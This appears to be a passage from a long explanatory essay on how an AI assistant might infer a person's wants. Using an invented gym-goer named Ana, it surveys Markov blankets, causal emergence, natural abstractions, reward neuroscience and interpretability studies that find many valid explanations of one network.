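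It is also unclear whether the model used the information that the probes found. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read it, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. They call the causal link an open challenge.

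Even with a proven causal link, the probes would show only what the model believed about the maze and which moves it was likely to make. The researchers labelled one square as the goal because the instructions told the model to go there, and the probe learned to find that square. A model trying to avoid the square would also need to represent where the square was.

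## Choosing the level of description and the edge of the person

A cell in Ana's body keeps its salt and water within limits, Ana keeps up her training, and the gym company keeps up its revenue. All three adjust when their circumstances change, so each can pass some test of agency. An AI that serves Ana therefore needs a further reason to draw the boundary around her, and a reason to describe what lies inside as a person with wants rather than as tissue or a set of routines. Some researchers hope to find such reasons in facts that do not depend on the observer.

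### Markov blankets

The best-known criterion for a boundary comes from statistics. In 1988, the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *Markov blanket* of a variable, the smallest set of other variables that screens it off from everything else. An observer who knows the values in the blanket learns nothing more about the variable from the rest.

An invented model of one of Ana's evenings has seven variables, three of which have no causes within the model: the length of her working day, the phone reminder and whether the gym is open.

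| Variable | What directly affects it |
|---|---|
| Tiredness | Length of the working day |
| Decision to train | Tiredness, phone reminder |
| Visit | Decision to train, whether the gym is open |
| Log entry | Visit |

A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of Ana's decision therefore contains her tiredness, the reminder, the visit and whether the gym is open. If an observer knows these four, the length of her working day and the log entry add no information about her decision. Whether the gym is open belongs in the blanket because it affects what the observer should conclude from a missed visit. If the gym was open and Ana did not visit, she probably decided to stay at home, but if it was closed, she may have decided to go and found the door locked.

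The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses blankets to define what counts as a thing, as part of the free energy principle, a theory of how living systems stay intact. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) divides a blanket into sensory states, which the outside directly affects, and active states, which it does not. The inside and the outside can influence each other only through the blanket, much as Ana learns about the gym through her eyes and changes it through her muscles. Other writers have used the idea to mark the limits of cells, minds, species and the biosphere.

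Friston's main demonstration, from 2013, is a simulated soup of particles that push and pull on their near neighbours. One third of the particles cannot exert electrochemical force on the others. Friston let the soup settle into a blob, recorded which particles affected which electrochemically, and treated the eight most densely connected particles as the inside. The particles in their blanket surrounded them like a cell membrane.

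Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, find this unsurprising because the forces act only at short range and the particles are crowded together. They also point out that the result depended on many choices. Friston decided in advance which particles were internal and left out the Newtonian forces that the simulation also contained. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a very different network.

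### The doctor's hammer

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that writers on the free energy principle have confused a "Pearl blanket", which is a feature of a statistical model, with a "Friston blanket", which is supposedly a physical boundary in the world. The success of the statistical tool is not evidence that the physical boundary exists.

Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spine make the leg kick, and they may fire because a doctor has tapped the tendon with a hammer or because the patient's brain has sent a command. Suppose an observer treats the brain's command as the patient's internal state. The hammer is then part of her Markov blanket, as though it were one of her sense organs, because it also causes the spinal neurons to fire. Extending the boundary to include those neurons does not help, because somebody else could move the leg by kicking it, and that kick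 would then be part of the blanket. In the model of Ana's evening, the gym's opening is part of the blanket of her decision for the same reason.

Bruineberg and colleagues also object that a blanket depends on the variables in the model. Someone who finds these models of Ana's evening too crude could add her setting out for the gym as a step between the decision and the visit. The decision then directly affects only her setting out, so the blanket no longer includes whether the gym is open, even though nothing about Ana or the gym has changed. An observer who keeps adding detail to find the last cause before the brain may end up at the chemicals in the nearest synapse, as Michael Anderson pointed out in 2017.

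Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction useful but too sharp. They describe a continuum from blankets as tools to blankets as real boundaries. On this view, Ana's skin might be a more real boundary than a line around Ana and her phone. An AI would still need a measure of how real a boundary is to use the idea. Another commentary, *There is no "inference within a model"*, argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether a mind ends at the body or extends into things like notebooks and phones.

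Researchers also disagree about how common blankets are. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions the assumption that a blanket forms whenever the inside and the outside of a system have no direct connection. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) replies that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones, and that most physical systems are large. If so, blankets are less useful for deciding which system is the agent, because Ana, her liver and the gym company would all have them.

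More recent work looks for blankets in data about how systems move and change. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines a type of object by the statistics of its blanket over time. According to the paper, this definition is specific to an environment. If Ana behaves very differently in a city full of reminders than on a walking holiday, she could count as a different type of object in each place.

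### Choosing a frame

Every part of the idea of an agent may depend on the observer's choices in the same way. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a standard definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal. They argue that checking any of these four conditions requires first making a commitment that the system itself does not settle. They call the set of four commitments a reference frame.

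To illustrate the choice of boundary, Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person feeling her way with a stick can count the stick as part of herself or as something she holds. Similarly, if Ana's phone is part of the agent, sending a reminder is one of the agent's actions; otherwise, the reminder is an event the agent responds to. Abel and colleagues also cite a 2019 result by Nan Jiang that an agent's best policy can depend on where the observer draws the line between the agent and its environment.

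Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues had already noted about their own test. Whether it has a goal depends on what counts as meaningfully pursuing one, since a broken thermostat that always gives the same setting fits the goal of giving that setting. Whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change. Ana trains when she is fresh and rests when she is tired. She is adapting if any change in her behaviour counts, but not if her rule has to change, because she has followed the same rule all along.

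Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and offer no formal proof. The argument supports the claim that anyone who calls a system an agent should state the frame, but it gives less support to their description of the choice of frame as arbitrary. Physicists also measure speed relative to a frame, but they have rules for converting measurements between frames, and some quantities are the same in all of them. Nobody has yet worked out such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that one principle might be how well the frame helps to predict or explain a system. An AI that followed this principle would again be scoring models of Ana by their predictions.

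### When a coarser description says more about causes

An observer who has settled on a boundary still has to choose a level of description inside it. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his collaborators proposed a measure for this in 2013. Hoel (2016) argues that a coarse description can be more informative about what causes what than a detailed one, which he calls *causal emergence*. People usually assume that the coarse description is at best a convenient abbreviation of the detailed one.

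In Quanta Magazine's *A theory of reality as more than the sum of its parts* (2017), the cognitive scientist Simon DeDeo, who was not involved in the work, explains that macroscopic states such as desires and beliefs can be the real causes, and that a finer description would miss them. If so, an AI would have a reason to model Ana as a person even if it could simulate her cells.

Hoel's original measure is *effective information*. The experimenter puts the system into each of its n possible states equally often and records the state that follows. The effective information is

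EI = H(E) − (1/n) Σ H(E | c)

where H is entropy in bits, E is the next state, and the sum runs over every starting state c. The measure is high when each state reliably leads to one next state and different states lead to different ones.

A very simple, invented version of Ana is in one of four states each week. She goes to the gym on foot, by bicycle or by bus, or she has stopped training. If she trained this week, she will train next week and choose at random among the three ways of getting there. If she has stopped, she will never start again.

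When the experimenter puts her into the four states equally often, the four next states are also equally frequent, so H(E) is 2 bits. After each of the three training states, the next state could be any of three with equal probability, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. After the fourth state there is no uncertainty. The average uncertainty across the four states is 1.189 bits, and subtracting this from H(E) leaves 0.811 bits of effective information.

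Suppose the observer merges the three training states into one, so that Ana is either training or has stopped. Each state then always leads to itself, and the effective information is 1 bit. Merging only walking and cycling gives a value between this one and the value with no states merged.

| Description of Ana's week | States | Effective information in bits | Maximum possible in bits | Share of the maximum |
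|---|---|---|---|---|
| On foot, bicycle, bus, stopped | 4 | 0.811 | 2 | 0.41 |
| On foot or bicycle, bus, stopped | 3 | 0.918 | 1.585 | 0.58 |
| Training, stopped | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coarsest description has the most effective information, even though the observer made it only by discarding detail. In a later essay, *Now published my new theory of emergence*, Hoel compares this to error correction, which lets a phone recover a clear signal from a noisy channel. "Training" is a more reliable cause than "cycling" because it stays the same however Ana travels.

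### Where the extra information comes from

Critics have focused on the instruction to use every state equally often. Three of the four states in the detailed description are training states, so the experimenter has Ana training in 75 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent in the coarse description. If the observer keeps the original 75 percent, the coarse description has 0.811 bits of effective information, the same as the detailed one. The coarse description's entire gain of 0.189 bits comes from changing how often the experimenter uses each state.

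The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to the theory along these lines. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, he describes it as the claim that scientific reductionism is false. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts his point that overall effective information does not rise at a coarser scale when the observer uses the actual frequencies of states. It replies that the quantity is then ordinary mutual information, which is not traditionally a measure of causation. The paper still finds gains for some individual transitions under the same frequencies.

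Hoel also defends the use of equal weights at each scale. Nobody measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would weight the switch's two positions by the number of atoms in each. Likewise, whether training this week leads to training next week should not depend on how many ways there are to reach the gym. This is a sensible way to study causes, but it concerns which comparisons are useful to an experimenter. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports the criticism that there is no empirical basis for preferring equal weights. It also describes the philosopher Joe Dewhurst's view that Hoel's theory explains a system better without showing that the system has any new causal powers.

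A different criticism, from Eberhardt and Lee (2022) in *Causal Emergence*, is that interventions on a coarse state can be seriously ambiguous. An experimenter can only make Ana train by having her walk, cycle or take the bus. The choice makes no difference in the example, because all three have the same effect on the following week. But if cycling home in the rain sometimes led her to give up, the effect of "training" would depend on how the experimenter brought it about. Eberhardt and Lee also show that dropping some variables and then merging states can give a different result from merging first.

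### The 2025 and 2026 revisions

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) tries to remove the dependence on equal weights. He scores each description by its *determinism*, how reliably each state leads to one next state, and its *specificity*, how far different states have different effects. Both range from 0 to 1. The score is their sum minus 1, which equals the share of the maximum in the table. He then credits each coarser description with whatever it adds to the score. For the simple Ana, the detailed description contributes 0.41, merging walking with cycling adds 0.17, and merging in the bus adds 0.42.

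Hoel reports that coarse descriptions can still gain when the observer uses the frequencies that actually occur. In the example, if the experimenter has Ana training in 75 percent of trials under both descriptions, the score still rises from 0.41 to 0.81. But both descriptions give 0.811 bits, and the score doubles only because the maximum falls from 2 bits to 1. A supporter can reply that the coarse description really is more reliable, since cycling this week makes cycling next week only one third likely, while training this week makes training next week certain. A critic can answer that it is more reliable because it predicts something easier.

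The original theory looked for the single best scale and could exclude all the others. In the revised theory, several scales can contribute to how a system works, and Hoel regards a system as more complex when their contributions are more evenly spread. His 2025 paper follows only one sequence of mergers at a time. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the analysis to a system's full structure of scales and classifies some systems as "top-heavy" and others as "bottom-heavy". A mix of scales probably describes a person more accurately than a single privileged level does, but it makes the theory less useful to someone who hoped it would choose one level.

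*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats causal emergence as a special case of a broader theory. A usable coarse description must reproduce how the system changes over time at the coarse level, and each coarse state must be an adequate substitute for the detailed states it summarises. "Training" meets the first requirement perfectly in the example. Whether it meets the second depends on what the observer needs to know. It would not help someone decide how many bicycle racks to install, for instance.

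Finding Ana's wants this way still has two problems. First, causal emergence favours coarse descriptions, many of which include nothing psychological. The highest-scoring description here contains only "training" and "stopped", so it is closer to the habit model than to an agential one. Second, a coarse description scores higher only if the detailed one contains some uncertainty or overlap. Hoel accepts that the gain disappears if every detailed state leads with certainty to its own unique successor, although he thinks most causal models in science are far from that. A capable AI would keep improving its detailed model of Ana, and the person-level description could lose its advantage as the AI removed noise.

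### Summaries that different learners share

Another proposal is to look at which descriptions learners come to use. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has abstractions that a wide variety of learners will find. "What Ana wants" might be one of them.

*Natural latents* are the main attempt to make this precise. A latent is a variable that the observer does not see directly but uses to summarise what is seen. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as Ana's attendance in two different years. A latent Λ is natural for them if it meets two conditions:

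- Once the observer knows Λ, learning X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂.
- The observer can work out Λ from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

If Ana trains at a steady rate and her evenings are otherwise independent, that rate is approximately a natural latent. Either year is enough to estimate the rate, and someone who knows the rate can't predict one year any better by also looking at the other.

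Two observers who find natural latents for the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, must agree. Suppose one has found Λ and the other Λ′. When Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Λ′ can be calculated from either part, so some calculation on X₁ always gives the same answer as a calculation on X₂. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so fixing Λ also fixes Λ′. By the same argument, fixing Λ′ fixes Λ. Each latent therefore contains exactly the information in the other, and the proof requires no assumptions about the observers' goals or how their minds work.

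The hypothesis assumes that different observers divide the world into the same parts. If the parts are all taken from two years of Ana's attendance, what they share is how often she trains, which is not a want. If the parts are her attendance, her shopping and her conversations with friends, what they share might be closer to caring about fitness. Defenders of the hypothesis answer that physics provides a preferred division, because things mostly affect what is near them. Critics reply that physicists also use other divisions, for example when they describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it.

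The requirement that each part reveal the latent is also too strict for many ordinary concepts. You can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, but you can from a large enough sample of the animal. Researchers are working on a weaker condition that would handle such cases. We probably need a weaker condition for wants too, since a single evening reveals very little about what Ana wants from her life.

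### Several natural concepts of what Ana wants

Steiner raises a different problem, that there may be too many natural abstractions. People talk about one another in several ways, each with its own concept that someone might call "human values". For Ana, these could include what she tends to choose, what she says she wants, what she would approve of after careful thought, and what her friends think would be good for her. If none of these is natural, the hypothesis does not help. But if one of them is, Steiner thinks it just as plausible that nearly all of them are, perhaps with a continuum of others in between.

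The uniqueness proof does not answer his objection, because each concept may be the natural latent of a different set of observations. Steiner still expects the structure of the world to rule out most of the options. People would have to narrow down the rest by choosing their examples carefully and setting a high standard for telling good results from bad ones. This may be hard when two natural concepts nearly coincide, as what is good for Ana and what looks good to her friends often do.

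*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if more of the efficient ways of learning about the world favour it, and if it is easier to find in the most efficient representations of the world. If so, AI systems would mostly use the most natural concept in each cluster, and the existence of others would matter less. The author guesses, without confidence, that the most natural concept of values is a minimal summary of the set of values people would be happy for a powerful AI to pursue, rather than the set itself.

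A commenter found this puzzling, because if AI systems learn something other than the values people want them to pursue, that sounds like the problem Steiner described. The exchange ends with the suggestion that the most natural concept is what all models of human values have in common, and that an AI could safely pursue it. Nobody gives an argument for the safety claim. Accounts of Ana might all agree only that she wants to avoid pain and keep her friends, which would be a poor basis for deciding how she should spend her evenings.

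### Similar learners or a similar world

Even if learners converge, they may do so because they resemble each other. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues for this with an imaginary game. An agent moves a cursor around a grid of 36 black or white pixels and can change the colour of the pixel under it. The agent scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half.

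If the agent has plenty of memory, its program can contain a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. If training heavily penalises long programs, the agent will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". An agent that scores points for a white rim and a black centre, under the same penalty, would have no use for those concepts and probably use "rim" and "centre" instead. The world and the agents' view of it are the same in each case. The author concludes that shared concepts reflect shared senses, surroundings, limits and goals, and that a hypothesis restricted to learners that share all of these would be close to trivial.

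In the comments, a defender of the hypothesis agrees that learners need roughly the same environment but rejects most of the other restrictions. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Agents with a single narrow goal may use only some of the natural concepts, but agents capable enough to pursue many goals would need nearly all of them. The defender also expects the set of natural concepts to be discrete, whereas Steiner thinks they could form a continuum. The defender accepts that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general-purpose learners with different goals and constraints did not converge.

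The pixel game doesn't test that claim, because its agents never need more than one goal and the author only predicts what they would learn. Critics of Wentworth's research programme worried that almost two years after he announced it, nobody had run a major experiment on its central claim, though he had run some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits.

Agreement between language models would be hard to interpret in any case. Two models trained on much the same human writing could represent wants in similar ways because they learned from the same writers. A stricter test would use models with different data, senses and goals, and would include cases where people don't want what they say they want.

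For Ana's assistant, though, it may not matter why learners converge, because the assistant only has to share a concept with Ana and the people around her. If similar learners develop similar concepts, its developers can make it similar to people in the relevant ways, for instance by training it on human conversation. But this resemblance could weaken later, as the assistant gains memory, instruments and tasks that no person has had.

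### Ana, her phone and the gym company

All three candidates have a Markov blanket in the model of Ana's evening. If her tiredness and her decision count as the inside of Ana, her blanket contains four variables: the length of her working day, the reminder, the visit and whether the gym is open. If the reminder also counts as inside, so that Ana and her phone form one agent, the blanket contains three. If the gym's opening and its log count as the inside of the company, the company's blanket contains two, Ana's decision and her visit. An AI that preferred the agent with the fewest connections to the outside would choose the company. Adding variables for the company's staff, suppliers and landlords to the model could easily reverse the order.

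Causal emergence can give equally odd results. Suppose the phone sends a reminder every other evening, and Ana always trains on the evening after a reminder and never otherwise. An observer who looks only at her past visits and treats the reminders as random can predict her next visit no better than chance, so Ana scores 0. Ana and the phone together have four states, but only the phone's state affects what happens next, so the pair scores 0.5. The phone alone scores 1. The best coarse description of the pair therefore leaves Ana out. Real people follow reminders much less reliably, and in the trial of WhatsApp messages, reminders did not increase visits at all. But the example shows that a system can be a very reliable cause without being the one whose wants matter.

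The company's description of Ana also does well by this measure. Her membership renews until she cancels, so paying one month leads to paying the next far more reliably than training one evening leads to training another. An observer who chose the description with the most reliable causes would describe her as a paying customer.

Where an assistant draws the boundary of a person affects how it treats her phone. Suppose Ana sets her reminders on a Sunday because she knows she will be tempted to stay at home later in the week. An assistant that draws the boundary at her skin might treat the reminders as outside pressure and switch them off to find out what she really wants. An assistant that counts the phone as part of her would protect them. Asking Ana why she set the reminders would be a better way to choose between these boundaries than calculating a Markov blanket.

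If naturalness comes in degrees, Ana-with-her-phone is probably the least natural of the three candidates, because hardly anyone has a concept of it. Ana's friends, doctor and bank all have a concept of Ana, and courts, tax offices and customers all have a concept of the company. That still leaves both Ana and the company. People routinely describe and predict the wants of each, so the assistant's developers would still have to specify which of the two it works for.

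## Looking for wants in the brain

Even if the developers of Ana's assistant decide that it works for Ana and should treat her as a person with wants, several models of her still predict the same evenings. So far the observer has mostly judged such models from outside, by how well they predict, how long they are or how they are organised. Many philosophers and neuroscientists think this leaves out the most important evidence, because they take a want to be a state inside Ana that causes her to act. On this view, a model that gives her a want is true only if she has that state in her head. Two models could therefore predict every evening equally well even if only one of them is true.

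### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument that internal workings matter. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour, and Block imagines a large team listing every one in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

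This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because people thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The argument also applies beyond conversation. Sense organs can distinguish only a limited number of inputs, so in principle a robot could act from a list in every situation it might meet.

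Block considers the objection that he is just giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the example of a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The player's moves are excellent, but anyone who learns of the trick stops treating them as evidence of his intelligence. Block argues that the ordinary concept of intelligence already takes account of where a performance comes from.

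Block's argument is about intelligence, but it bears on one of the degenerate accounts of Ana, in which she wants nothing and her planner is a lookup machine that returns her behaviour. If an observer found a state in Ana's brain that represented being fit, and that competed with her tiredness to determine what she did, the account would be false despite its perfect predictions. Block also accepts an older objection to defining desires by behaviour. Someone who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if she recognises it and doesn't want something else more.

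A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine is not an example of identical behaviour produced by different inner processing. Block admits he hasn't shown that the machine could duplicate every response of a real person, though he adds that the team could work out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological or physiological theory of her.

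A more serious limitation for Ana's assistant is that Block rules out only one kind of processing. He allows that intelligent Martians might process information very differently from people, and he says little about what intelligent processing requires. Even if a lookup table has no wants, that doesn't show which of the other mechanisms that might be in Ana's head are her wants.

### Byrnes and the machinery of motivation

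Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms with AI safety in mind, has a more specific proposal. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), he argues that desires, preferences and values all consist of a brain signal he calls valence. Roughly, the signal scores a person's current thought. If the thought of packing her gym bag gets a high score, Ana keeps the thought and acts on it. If the score is low, another thought replaces it. In the series' *Introduction*, Byrnes describes valence as closer to motivation than to pleasure. He doesn't claim that understanding the signal would explain everything about values, just as understanding atoms doesn't explain everything made of them.

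Byrnes discussed this difference in approach with Steiner, who starts from many models of one person that agree in familiar situations and diverge in strange ones. Byrnes suggested dropping the word "model" and saying that a person has many preferences, which sometimes conflict. For example, a person may want both to save lives and not to kill, but be able to save several people only by killing one. Steiner accepted the wording but doubted that the models correspond to separate parts of a person. A thermostat also has several good descriptions, and nobody thinks it contains several agents that bargain with each other.

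Byrnes replied that he and Steiner were doing different jobs. Steiner was thinking about how an AI would model what a human wants, while Byrnes was studying the machinery that produces human motivation. But the two jobs are connected. If Byrnes is right about the machinery, an AI could reject models of Ana that contradict his account. An AI that knew all the machinery would still have to decide which parts of it to count as her wants, and that is a question about how to model her.

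According to Byrnes's *Reward Function Design*, the innate drives behind human sociality, morality and self-image respond to a person's thoughts as well as to outward results. Brain circuits extract crude information about what she is thinking, and this affects how much reward she gets. Ana might therefore find it rewarding to imagine that her friends admire her discipline, but a log of her evenings wouldn't record that.

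Some psychologists doubt that there is any single thing in the brain to find. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* argues that motivation is a pattern people construe from regularities in what they experience and do, not a unitary cause of behaviour, and that researchers should study the mental computations that produce the pattern. On this view, searching Ana's brain for her motivation to train would be like searching an engine for its reliability. Valence might still be one of the underlying computations, but an observer couldn't assume that each want people talk about has its own place in the brain.

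### Three experiments on reward and value

Neuroscientists have found several signals that could be parts of this machinery. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. An unexpected drop made the neurons fire. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue came shortly before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing fell below its usual rate when the juice was due.

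In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that this pattern matches a quantity from reinforcement learning called the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the animal has just received, V(s) is the future reward it expected in its previous state, V(s′) is what it expects now, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. When the cue appears without warning, expected reward rises from 0 to 1, so δ is 1. When the juice arrives on time, the animal receives the 1 it expected, so δ is 0. If the juice doesn't come, δ is −1.

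The signal is useful for learning, but it doesn't measure how much an animal wants something. A monkey still wants juice after its neurons stop responding to each drop. An assistant that used bursts of dopamine to measure what Ana wants might conclude that she no longer cared about anything she had learned to expect.

A different signal seems to represent the value of unlike goods on a common scale. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey chose one drop of the first juice as often as three drops of the second, the researchers could treat the first as three times as valuable to the monkey. Some neurons tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, regardless of where the offers appeared and which movement the monkey made. Such a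 scale could let Ana's brain compare a training session with an evening of rest.

But the researchers calculated the values from the monkeys' choices and then looked for neurons whose activity matched them. A low value for Ana's training session could therefore still come from a weak want or a false belief.

Kent Berridge's experiments come closer to separating states that look alike from outside. In 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and, separately, to associate a light with free pellets. They then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, into the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. During the test, when the lever produced no sugar, the light made the rats press more, and the drug increased this effect. In another test, the researchers put sugar solution into the rats' mouths and watched their faces, because rats lick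 their lips at sweet tastes. Doses that increased the pressing did not increase these reactions.

Berridge calls the state behind the lever pressing "wanting" and the state behind the facial reactions "liking". The drug made the rats want sugar more without making them like it more. Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have since argued that distinct networks deep in the brain produce the two states in both humans and animals, although they normally work together. The evidence for liking was also behaviour, but an observer who saw only the lever pressing could easily have concluded that the rats enjoyed the sugar more. These findings support looking inside a person's brain, or at least intervening there, before inferring what she wants from what she pursues.

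### Which of these states is what Ana wants

The same finding makes it harder to say what an observer should look for. When Ana's phone buzzes, she may feel a strong urge to go to the gym and then find the session dull. She may enjoy every walk with her sister but feel no urge to arrange one. There is some reason to treat either the urge ("wanting") or the enjoyment ("liking") as what she wants. The same is true of her considered judgement, which may match neither.

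In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Patrick Butlin asks which of the many kinds of human value an AI should adopt. His examples include choices, desires, beliefs about what is good, and the values the brain assigns to actions. He focuses on a person's reward function, her innate disposition to treat some things as valuable when she learns. It gives positive value to food and some social contact, and negative value to injury. Ice cream, books and particular friends are not rewards in his sense, because she has to learn to value them. He calls the reward function a person's most fundamental values because she learns her other values from it, and those also depend on her circumstances.

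Butlin assesses whether the reward function is a good target for AI. He requires that a life scoring highly on the chosen values be good for the person living it. A life high in reward would probably include food, good relationships and little physical suffering. If progress in learning is also rewarding, as some researchers argue, such a life would include knowledge and skill.

However, Butlin sees serious difficulties. In standard reinforcement learning, reward comes to the agent from its environment, but the brain generates its own reward signals. If this means that the agent is only part of the mind, electrically stimulating the brain could produce a life full of reward. It is also unclear how reward relates to pleasure, and if they are the same, a lifetime of pleasant simulated experience would score highly. Finally, people seem to have several systems for learning values. If these use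 different reward functions, no one has a single reward function, and reinforcement learning may be a poor model of people.

*Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between the states an agent has learned to pursue and the measure of success that trained it. For instance, a person pursues ice cream, while the measure of success is the reward signal from eating it. The table below applies these distinctions to an invented version of Ana.

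| Candidate for what Ana wants | Evidence in her case | What an assistant might do for her |
|---|---|---|
| What attracts her | A reminder draws her to the gym | Keep sending reminders |
| What she enjoys | Walks please her more than training does | Replace some training with walks |
| The reward that shaped her habits | Approval from friends taught her to value fitness | Find easier ways for her to win approval |
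| What she judges best | She thinks her health matters more than her enjoyment | Help her keep training |

Better measurements could show more clearly how these states differ and affect each other. But Butlin requires that the choice among them lead to a life that is good for Ana, and the measurements wouldn't settle whether it does.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even after the developers choose a kind of state, such as the one that motivates Ana, they still need the correct account of how her brain produces it. An artificial neural network is a good place to test whether only one such account exists, because researchers can see every unit and run the network on any input.

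Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. An algorithm could do this by checking that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. It could also check whether the inputs are both on or both off, and answer yes if they are not. The researchers wanted to know which steps the network used and where in the network they happened.

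They first looked for circuits, subsets of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logical steps, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for them. To test a match, they copied the state of some units from one run into another and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 ways of locating them in the network.

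Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

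Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. For one network, Méloux and colleagues list four algorithms that fit, and two of them can use the same pair of units with the labels reversed. A unit that means "both inputs are on" in one algorithm means "they are not both on" in the other, a difference that hardly matters for logic gates.

Suppose an observer finds neurons in Ana's brain that fire most for the option she then chooses. Their firing could represent how much she wants each option, in which case she succeeds in choosing what she wants. It could also represent how much she wants to avoid each option, in which case she consistently fails and chooses what she most wants to avoid. Any experiment that alters the firing will alter her choice in the same way under both descriptions, so such experiments can't rule out either the sensible account of Ana or its mirror image.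 The observer could again reject the mirror image by assuming that Ana is competent, but the experiments don't show that she is.

### When almost any algorithm fits

Méloux and colleagues matched the steps of an algorithm to particular units. Many networks spread information across units, so researchers often allow a mathematical translation between the network's states and the algorithm's. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on this translation, the usual test for a match is uninformative, because under certain assumptions any algorithm that performs a task matches any network that performs it.

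The theorem has five assumptions: the possible inputs form a countable set, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can produce every output, the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and the network solves the task. If the theorem applied to Ana's brain, an observer could match its states to almost any account of how she chooses, much as any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces her behaviour.

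In experiments, the researchers used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Tom and Ana met at the gym, and Ana gave a towel to" with the right name. Their algorithm first works out whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. With a flexible enough translation, it perfectly matched even models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In a different task, one algorithm stayed at about 50 percent with every translation they tried. They think this was because even their flexible translation was not powerful enough.

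The translation also matched poorly when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect match in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and their theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a translation from limited data.

### From networks to brains

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to brains, which are noisy and discard much of the information that reaches them. But neuroscientists have weaker tests than the researchers who found too many explanations. They record only a small fraction of a person's neurons and can't copy the exact state of her brain from one evening into another. They do know about anatomy, development, drugs and injuries, though, and can use this knowledge to rule out explanations that fit a set of recordings.

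A brain also performs a huge number of tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. That is encouraging, but larger networks had more explanations, and nobody knows how these two effects would balance in a brain.

Researchers can narrow down the explanations in several ways, one of which is to allow only linear translations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, these can do little more than rotate the space of the network's states. In their largest language model, the match under this restriction improved roughly in step with the model's performance on the task. They find this suggestive but can't give a formal reason to prefer linear translations, and other research has found information that networks store in non-linear form. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a single answer, since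 Méloux and colleagues found many perfect matches even under a stricter rule that assigned each step to particular units.

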